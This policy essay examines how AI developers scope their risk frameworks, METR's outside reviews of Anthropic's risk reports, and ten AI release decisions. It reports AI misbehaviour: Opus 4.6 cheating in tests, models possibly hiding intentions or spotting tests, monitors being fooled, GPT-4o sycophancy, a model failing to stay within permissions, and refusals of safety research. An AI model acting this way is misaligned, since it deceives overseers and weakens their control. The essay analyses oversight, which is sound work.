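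The warning criterion is a good reason to treat job losses differently from pandemics. Unemployment figures come out regularly, and governments can respond as they rise, whereas a new pathogen may spread widely before anyone recognises it. The historical criterion is less suited to second-order effects. For example, there has never been a time when many banks relied on the same AI model for advice, so past crises are little guide to how dangerous that would be.

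*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human preprint by the risk scholar Maynard, challenges how developers choose which risks their frameworks cover. It compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's framework. A risk is more likely to stay if the company can measure it, if it is severe enough, if someone can audit the company's response, and if addressing it doesn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage. Maynard calls the risks that don't pass these filters "orphan risks". Companies may still work on them, but without published thresholds or prior commitments to act.

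OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, the risk that models could change people's beliefs, on the same low-to-critical scale as cyberattacks and weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit the new criteria for severe harm. The company said it would handle such risks through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

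Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list of risks in May 2026, when the company published a Frontier Governance Framework in response to laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including large-scale influence operations and election interference. The change came because regulators now influenced the list. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly increased in the meantime. He finds that the four companies describe manipulation fluently where the law requires them to, but most leave it out of the frameworks they design for themselves.

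These examples show that factors other than the size of each risk affect which risks a company lists, but not that a longer list would have prevented any harm. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks, as would be expected if Anthropic is right that covering more risks spreads effort too thinly. An executive would probably find a thorough analysis of four risks more useful than a document with two paragraphs on each of 40.

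A short list can also miss some of the ways a threat it names could happen. Anthropic argues that its eight pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would block, account for the vast majority of the sabotage risk it is concerned with. thezvi replies that a company can't show it is ready for surprises by explaining how it would stop eight things it has already thought about. Testing the safeguards on pathways that their designers hadn't seen would be more convincing. For example, a second team could write several new pathways after the first team had finished, and Anthropic could publish how many the existing safeguards would block.

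The need for depth explains why Anthropic doesn't build safeguards for every risk, but not why risks outside the main list should have no one responsible for them. A developer could keep its detailed analysis to three or four threats and add a page listing the other effects it considered, who in the company is responsible for each, and what evidence would move one onto the main list. Acceleration would be a sensible first entry for Anthropic. The company accepts that acceleration qualifies every other finding in the report, but hasn't rated it or set conditions for reassessing it.

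## How outside reviewers check the analysis

Readers of Anthropic's February report can question its reasoning, but they can't see the survey answers, test transcripts or redacted passages behind its ratings. An outside reviewer can see some of this evidence and ask for more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk analyses since 2025. In its published reviews, it describes what it saw, what it asked and what Anthropic changed.

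### The 2025 pilot

The first analysis covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which customers were already using. Anthropic (2025) presented it as practice for more capable models, and no decision under the company's scaling policy depended on it. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, including the text it planned to redact. It also shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of test data, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomous abilities.

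METR then asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish. METR asked follow-up questions on five subjects, and one exposed a mistake about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions, so it is less useful if training has taught the model to leave those signs out. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

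METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is reassuring but weak evidence. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

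METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could have bad intentions without writing them down, or could recognise a test without saying so. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models. Anthropic edited the report in response to the reviews, mainly to clarify the existing situation rather than to add safeguards.

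### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR began its next review on 11 February 2026, again after the model's release. It saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and asked about more than two dozen points. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible", though it found much of the supporting evidence weak.

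Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to test whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, and METR expects models to recognise such scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

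Anthropic resolved some of METR's doubts by answering questions privately. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that a basic check by staff suggested these were no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

In another answer, Anthropic said that an experiment testing the model's ability to complete a suspicious task unnoticed was flawed and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had flaws nobody had caught.

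Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR published reviews of both the original report and the revision. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original, since it covers the report as METR received it. Publishing both lets readers see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed only after METR pointed them out.

### The survey behind the automated research rating

METR's third review covered the automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had based its "very low" rating mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 was likely to replace an entry-level researcher soon. METR obtained the survey questions, an internal review and some of the company's measurements of research speed, and also used answers from its previous review. It does not say how many questions it asked for the third review.

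METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the result was weaker than it looked. Five of the 16 employees at first gave more worrying answers, with three saying a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up only with those five, which could have pushed the results towards lower risk. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure on the employees, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

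The answer choices were also too coarse. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so the result would have been the same if all of them had put the chance at 40%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR based its own conclusion partly on its own tests and partly on months of customer use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the original report.

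METR's reasoning is sound, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model, because it relies on months of public use after the release. The sabotage review has the same limitation, since METR said its confidence depended partly on customers having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By the time METR published its third review on 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the February analysis nor the review covered.

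The table compares how long the reviews took, what METR dropped from its lists of objections, and how much control Anthropic had over publication.

| Review | Days from first documents to publication | Objections dropped | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | 69 | Significant ones fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
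| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 29 | 2 significant and 6 minor, after revisions | Could veto the review; METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information |
| Automated research section | 63 | 1 significant and 1 minor, in anticipation of revisions | Could veto the review; no redactions |

The last row depends on changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, such as correcting the miscounted survey answer. The table also doesn't measure how much safer the models became, because a company can resolve an objection by explaining itself better.

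### The terms of a review

Anthropic's scaling policy sets out terms for future reviews. The company chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and needs the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people involved can't be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff, but they can be friends or former colleagues.

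The policy does not specify who pays the reviewers. It advises against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but an organisation that earned 90% of its income from them could still qualify. It would be safer for the Trust to choose the reviewer and pay from a budget that executives can't cut after a bad review.

Reviewers may see all of the text except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic may split the sections among several reviewers, in which case someone needs to check that the sections are consistent. Access to staff is less certain, since Anthropic says only that it expects to spend some time answering questions. METR's experience suggests that access to staff matters more than access to the full text. The redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on the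 conclusions, whereas Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop or downgrade several objections. Reviewers should also be able to inspect the records behind an answer, which would have helped METR with the computing estimates it couldn't verify.

Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. Only one of METR's three reviews was published that quickly. A month is enough to examine an argument and ask questions, but probably not to repeat the main experiments. A longer review could be more thorough, but it might come out shortly before the next Risk Report.

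Under the policy, reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. METR had less freedom in 2026, when Anthropic could veto its reviews. Even an unused veto makes a review less credible, because readers can't tell whether the reviewer softened a criticism to get it published. Anthropic let METR announce that it was conducting each review, though, so blocking one would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. It obtained better terms for a separate pilot assessment of several developers, who had no right to approve the resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR warns that the pilot still wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

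Outside reviewers have no power over the release. Anthropic's executives normally approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the outside reviewer may receive it up to a week after that, so the review will often begin after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

Outside reviewers can check the analysis before release if the developer gives them early access. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 in which OpenAI gave METR access and answered a checklist of assumptions. METR was mainly testing the model, which is different from reviewing a company's own risk analysis.

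A reviewer could influence a release without having a veto over it. For example, a developer could promise to read the review and publish a reply to each significant objection before launching a model. With a 30-day review, this might delay a launch by a month or more. That would be a disadvantage in a competitive market, but the developer could shorten the delay by sending the reviewer drafts while its own tests were still running.

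### The review the Trust did not request

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent a public reader from meaningfully judging the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model crosses the threshold. The redactions meet the second condition if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust considers them that serious.

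Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review when those conditions aren't met. It had not requested one for the August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and thezvi. Neither account gives the Trust's reason. thezvi thinks the Trust should at least request a review next time.

Anthropic published a review of its draft by one of its own models, Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model described the draft as largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and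 said that, given more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail.

A model can search far more of a company's records in 24 minutes than a person could, and outsiders can check some of its criticisms. But its praise is weak evidence. One question in the report was whether Claude models might deceive Anthropic, and a model that did so could also write a reassuring review.

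Other gaps are harder to find because the company doesn't know about them either. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs, so the company's usual checks could not find the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its risk rating for February.

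METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on biological weapons. A reviewer who checked only the text might have missed the gap anyway, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. It would have helped to ask Anthropic for a list of every way to access the model, with records showing that the filters ran on each one.

### Insiders, governments and embedded evaluators

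Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team can question an analysis earlier than an outsider can. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an outside review by METR. Employees know how the company trains its models and which colleague to ask, but they depend on it for their jobs, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. METR read drafts of the internal reviews. Reading them can help an outside reviewer find weak points and see whether the company acted on its staff's criticism.

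Government institutes test models more often than they review a company's written argument. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute found that earlier Claude models often refused to take part in AI safety research, and Anthropic discussed this behaviour in its Opus 4.6 report. A government can also bring in weapons specialists and classified intelligence. METR, by contrast, said it lacked the expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity to investigate whether AI research would be the first dangerous field to become automated. But where the law doesn't require access, an institute needs the developer's permission, and its government may want a domestic company to release a model quickly.

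An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead of waiting for documents. METR (2026) describes a small precedent at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks testing the software that monitors AI agents, with access to internal systems. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. A reviewer who had only read a description of the monitors could hardly have discovered either fact.

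The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. In early October the pledges were less than a month old, too recent to judge by their results. Their value will depend on whether evaluators can choose what to investigate, see a model before its launch and publish without the company's approval. Evaluators who stay for years may start to think like colleagues, so it would make sense to rotate them and have their own organisation, not the developer, decide when they leave.

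### Why developers limit access

Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting text from its public reports: legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. METR mostly agreed with how the company had applied these reasons. It thought that publishing the five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report would have had some downside for Anthropic and that the public would have learned little about the risk from them, but that the company could have released some information from one passage.

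These reasons are weaker when the reader is a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Many employees already see the unredacted Risk Report, so a few more readers should add little risk of a leak. A more serious concern is that a reviewer who works with several developers learns secrets from each. A company could deal with this by letting reviewers read its most sensitive files only on its own computers. Answering reviewers' questions also takes senior researchers' time, but the chain-of-thought mistake shows that this can benefit the developer too.

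Redactions are also easier to notice than omissions. The automated research section of the February report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, yet Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer could list the unpublished evidence that affected its verdict, in general terms if necessary.

Members of the US Congress have also pressed Anthropic for more information about specific incidents. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they called the company's unwillingness to provide information they had requested "deeply concerning". Anthropic had committed to working with METR on an independent review of three incidents, and the members asked whether the company would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date.

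### What reviewers rarely examine

Anthropic asks reviewers to judge whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks" and whether its reasoning is sound, to say where they disagree, and to suggest how to reduce the risks. A reviewer can do all of this without considering a risk that the company left out. METR notes in its sabotage reviews that Anthropic's reports did not cover other possible harms, and METR stayed within that scope.

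METR considered some reactions to the release. In its Opus 4.6 review, it objected that Anthropic had not stated that its conclusion also depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR could raise this second-order effect because one of Anthropic's eight pathways already covered sabotage at other developers.

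METR's reviews did not cover job losses, dependence on a few suppliers, or Anthropic's finding that its benefits to society outweigh its risks. Specialists in AI evaluation may not be the right people to judge these. A labour economist would be better placed to review the effect on jobs, but would need access to the developer's data on how customers use the model, and those customers' privacy would have to be protected.

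A developer could get a broader review by asking outsiders to write their own list of consequences before reading the developer's. The hospital study of two separate teams suggests that this would turn up effects the developer had missed. The developer could then publish both lists and explain why it left out any effect that only the outsiders named.

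## Whether written analysis has changed AI release decisions

Outside reviewers mostly read a risk analysis after the company has decided whether to release the system, so any influence on that decision has to come from the company's own work. At least ten release decisions since 2019 have enough public documentation to look for that influence. For most of them, only the company has explained why it made the decision.

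### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects. AI researchers normally published their trained models, but OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the full one. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It also predicts that the public will have to become more sceptical of text online. No one had misused GPT-2 yet, because no one outside OpenAI had access to it.

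In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it changed its position in May to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By then OpenAI was describing staged release as its original plan, although it had not announced this in February.

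OpenAI's reasons for releasing larger versions of GPT-2 changed over time. In May, it judged that many other groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Research results from that summer gave reasons for caution. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting machine-written text was right at most about 95% of the time, and OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. OpenAI wrote that the credibility research made it more cautious, but it still released the larger model.

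The November results were mixed too. Readers gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The company found people discussing misuse, but they had little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute that interest to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have produced some of the interest in misuse that the company was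 monitoring. Governments and organised criminals are much harder to observe, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence of what they were doing.

Many researchers doubted that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Critics claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The claim about publicity is hard to rule out because OpenAI published its list of harms and its decision on the same day.

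Even so, this is the clearest case of a written list of harms delaying a release. The delay lasted nine months, which was reasonable given that *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* suggests serious research on a model's social effects takes anywhere from several weeks to years. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because GPT-2 was a research model without paying customers, and if the critics were right, the company even benefited somewhat from the delay. A company that held back a commercial model for nine months today would give up far more.

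### The GPT-4 forecasts

Four years later, OpenAI came closer than almost any other developer has to comparing release options by their second- and third-order effects. It worried that launching GPT-4 would intensify the race between AI developers, which could lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. It called this acceleration risk. OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, publicity and sales approach would affect concrete indicators of that risk.

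The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the additional six months, and gave no reason for this. It did comment on publicity, saying that recent launches had shown the limits of a quiet approach when anyone can easily use a new capability.

The system card has at least two versions, which differ on how long OpenAI spent on safety work before the launch. In an early version, OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was one of the reasons it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. The version now on its website gives six months, with a footnote explaining that some safety work began earlier. The sentence about the forecasts is the same in both.

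"Six months" now appears twice in one paragraph with different meanings. The forecasters were estimating the effect of six months beyond the preparation OpenAI had already done, which would have moved the launch to about September 2023. A hurried reader could conclude instead that they favoured a six-month delay and that OpenAI took it.

Concern about racing may still have lengthened the preparation, as OpenAI implies. But the company gives no earlier launch date for comparison, and it also used those months for testing and retraining it would have needed anyway. Even if the concern did cause a delay, the forecasts are not known to have added to it.

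Launching may have been the right decision. OpenAI did not publish the forecasters' probabilities or their indicators, so outsiders can't tell how much another six months would have reduced racing. Waiting also leaves customers without the model and might let a less careful competitor launch first. OpenAI described its forecasting method as experimental, which is a fair reason to give the results limited weight, but it did not give this or any other reason for not waiting.

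Tests had a more visible effect on GPT-4 than written analysis did. More than 50 outside experts tested early versions and found, for example, that the model would explain how to make dangerous chemicals at home. OpenAI then trained the launch version to refuse such requests. The company reports that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

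The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and found that they could not. It had no access to the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require more experiments on the final version, but launched it before those experiments were done.

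### A known risk with no launch test

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Neither the discussions nor the research had led to a test that an update had to pass before launch.

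The tests that OpenAI did have gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those to the old version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI followed the test results and user data rather than the testers' impressions. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

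The users' approval was a poor guide because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI suspects that training the model on users' ratings helped cause the problem. A company that relies on ratings to approve a launch will tend to miss harms that users find pleasant at first.

The failed launch led OpenAI to make changes that the earlier discussions had not produced. It started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user data look good.

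### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with much stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. Its scaling policy at the time set capability thresholds, including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model needed a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if it reached that threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was far enough below it.

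Opus 4 fell into this uncertain zone. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites a TIME report in which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the model had done better than its predecessors in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic could not clearly rule out the need for the protections, so it launched Opus 4 with them. Filters blocked a narrow class of weapons-related questions and answers, staff monitored for attempts to bypass the filters, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One control slowed outgoing data so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

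Anthropic describes the protections as a precaution that its policy allowed but did not require. But by its own account, the policy required them for any model that the company had not yet shown to be safely below the threshold. Either way, an inconclusive test was enough to change the release, because the policy put the burden of proof on the company.

The written analysis also had an effect before the test result was available. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model did not need the stricter protections but that a later one might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing those protections then. If it had waited for the results on Opus 4, it might have had to choose between a long delay and a launch without adequate safeguards.

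### Claude Mythos Preview and Model 2

In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model's cybersecurity capabilities made a broad release irresponsible. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

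Anthropic ruled out a general release because of what the model could do. It still shared the model because it expected less careful developers to build similar ones eventually, and it wanted defenders to get ahead of attackers before that happened. If no competitor could have caught up, keeping the model private would have been safer. This second-order reasoning shaped who got access, but it had no apparent part in the decision to withhold general access.

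The length of the system card is not evidence that it influenced the decision, because Anthropic published the two together. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for limiting the release, since a model that is expensive to run is easier to offer to a few partners than to millions of customers.

The case of Model 2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic disclosed the model in its August 2026 Risk Report and described it as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. Employees use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate engineering work. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release it, and SiliconANGLE gives no reason.

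Safety is one possible explanation. Model 2 may also cost too much to run, or Anthropic may have expected to have something better to sell soon. It may also have built the model for internal use from the start and never planned to release it. "Model 2" is a placeholder name, so outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic later sold the model, or a version of it, under another name. Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily when the report came out, so the analysis had evidently not ruled out internal use.

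### Releases that the US government interrupted

The export control order of summer 2026 shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted the rollout of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy does not list the Anthropic models, but Claude Fable 5 was probably the main one. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a July TechCrunch article that says the government evaluated and approved the public release of Fable and OpenAI's Sol without explaining how.

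Outsiders can't tell whether officials read the companies' risk analyses before they acted, or relied on classified tests or something else, because the government published no criteria. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the federal centre that assesses AI models to stop publishing its results. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and no rules for choosing those organisations were published either.

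De Mooy wants each government review to end in one of a fixed set of decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length, or restriction under a named law. Each decision would come with written reasons. The options are close to the five outcomes used for developers, which would make it possible to compare the government's decisions with the developers' analyses.

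A pre-release document could have covered how such a shutdown would affect customers. A developer can't predict a particular order, but it can tell customers before launch what to do if the model becomes unavailable.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Before it developed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had defined Critical as its most dangerous level of capability. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to selected organisations and then more widely.

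As with Opus 4, a written threshold came first, then uncertainty about whether the model had crossed it, then restrictions. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which presumably also made the company more careful. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the caution came from the threshold and how much from the break-in.

At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. If OpenAI never releases the model, this is the strongest outcome in any of these cases; otherwise, it is a delay. The fault was in the model's behaviour rather than in how dangerous its abilities were. Before the GPT-4o mistake, OpenAI used its tests for behavioural problems more to track progress than to block launches.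 The July break-in is a more obvious explanation for the decision than the promise OpenAI made in 2025.

### The ten cases compared

The table places the cases on the five-step scale and gives the cause that the company or the press reported.

| Case | What existed in writing or discussion beforehand | Outcome | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | List of feared misuses | Delayed by nine months, compared with normal practice | Fear of misuse, with no incident |
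| GPT-4 (2023) | Forecasts about racing, and expert tests | Given added safeguards; no known change from the forecasts | Test results for the safeguards; no reason given for not waiting |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Discussion of sycophancy, but no launch test | Unchanged, then withdrawn within days | Users' approval, then the model's behaviour after launch |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Threshold for help with weapons | Given added safeguards | Tests that could not rule out the danger |
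| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | System card; its influence is unknown | Narrowed to selected partners | Cyber capabilities, and the expectation that others would catch up |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | No known link to a written analysis | Suspended for 19 days after launch | Government order |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | No known link to a written analysis | Narrowed for two weeks | Government review |
| Model 2 (2026) | Risk Report, published while staff were using the model | Unknown, because any earlier plan is secret | None given |
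| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Threshold for cyberattacks | Narrowed, with added safeguards | Cyber capabilities at the Critical level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Unknown | Cancelled or delayed | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its permissions |

Findings about what the model could do, or how it behaved in tests, were the main reported reason for the decisions on Opus 4, Mythos Preview and both versions of Astra. They also led to the safeguards on GPT-4. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update after an incident, and the government intervened twice. GPT-2 is the only model a developer held back purely for fear of what people might do with it, without an incident or a failed safety test. In none of the ten cases did a developer hold back or restrict a model because it might cost people their jobs or leave many companies dependent on one supplier. The closest any case comes to a decision based on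 such wider effects is GPT-4, where concern about racing may have lengthened the preparation.

### Why tests have more influence

The pattern in these ten cases fits the hypothesis that test results and incidents change release decisions, while lists of second-order effects seldom do. But ten cases is a small sample, and three features of the evidence make the pattern look stronger than it is.

Developers have rarely written down second-order effects in a form that could influence a launch. The GPT-4 forecasts are the only case here in which a company compared release options by how competitors would react. They had no visible effect, but one case doesn't show that such forecasts fail in general. Most of OpenAI's other predictions for GPT-4, such as those about jobs and banks, weren't tied to a particular decision, so executives who took them seriously still wouldn't have known what to change.

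The tests that affected release decisions often had a rule attached. Anthropic had said in advance what it would do if it couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous, and OpenAI had made a similar commitment for the Critical level. Nobody had promised to delay GPT-4 if forecasters thought a delay would reduce racing by a set amount. With such a commitment, the forecast might have changed the launch. OpenAI overruled GPT-4o's testers, who had evidence but no rule requiring the company to act on it.

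Companies also choose which reasons to publish. A test result sounds objective and reflects well on the company's procedures, so an executive who delays a launch mainly out of worry about the public's reaction has reason to mention the test. Second-order concerns could therefore have more influence than these accounts suggest. They could also have had less influence on GPT-4's release, since OpenAI had a strong incentive to attribute part of its long preparation to worry about racing.

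Part of the difference is that a failed test is easier to act on than a forecast. If a model explains how to make a poison, engineers can train it to refuse, repeat the test and launch. The harm is clearly connected to the company's own product, and the remedy may take a few weeks. The forecasters' main remedy for racing was to wait half a year, which would not have ended the race. OpenAI would have borne the whole burden of the delay, while some of the benefit went to its competitors.

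Second-order effects therefore seem most likely to influence a release when they suggest a change the developer can make without giving up much. Project Glasswing was such a change. Anthropic had already ruled out a general release, so it lost little by giving defenders early access. A developer that wants its analysis to affect a release should look for changes of this kind, such as who gets the model first, and not expect a prediction about society to stop the launch of a model that has passed its tests.

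### Whether scenarios decide which tests are run

Defenders of written scenarios can argue that comparing them with test results is unfair, because a company only tests for dangers that somebody has thought of. On this view, a decision attributed to a test result began with a scenario.

Two cases give considerable support to the view that written analysis influences what developers test for before release. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 could advise novices on biological weapons because its threat models already included such people. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, although no AI system was known to have done so. OpenAI's reason for the test was a theoretical argument that a system pursuing almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Without that argument, few people would have thought to test whether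 GPT-4 could rent a server.

GPT-2 provides the most direct evidence, because OpenAI published its concerns about the model and then arranged research that largely matched them. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's articles, which matched OpenAI's concern about fake news, and the Middlebury Institute studied extremists, which matched its concern about political actors. The University of Texas studied how to detect generated text. Only the University of Oregon's work on bias is hard to match to the four misuses OpenAI had listed, though OpenAI mentioned biased language when it explained its release decision.

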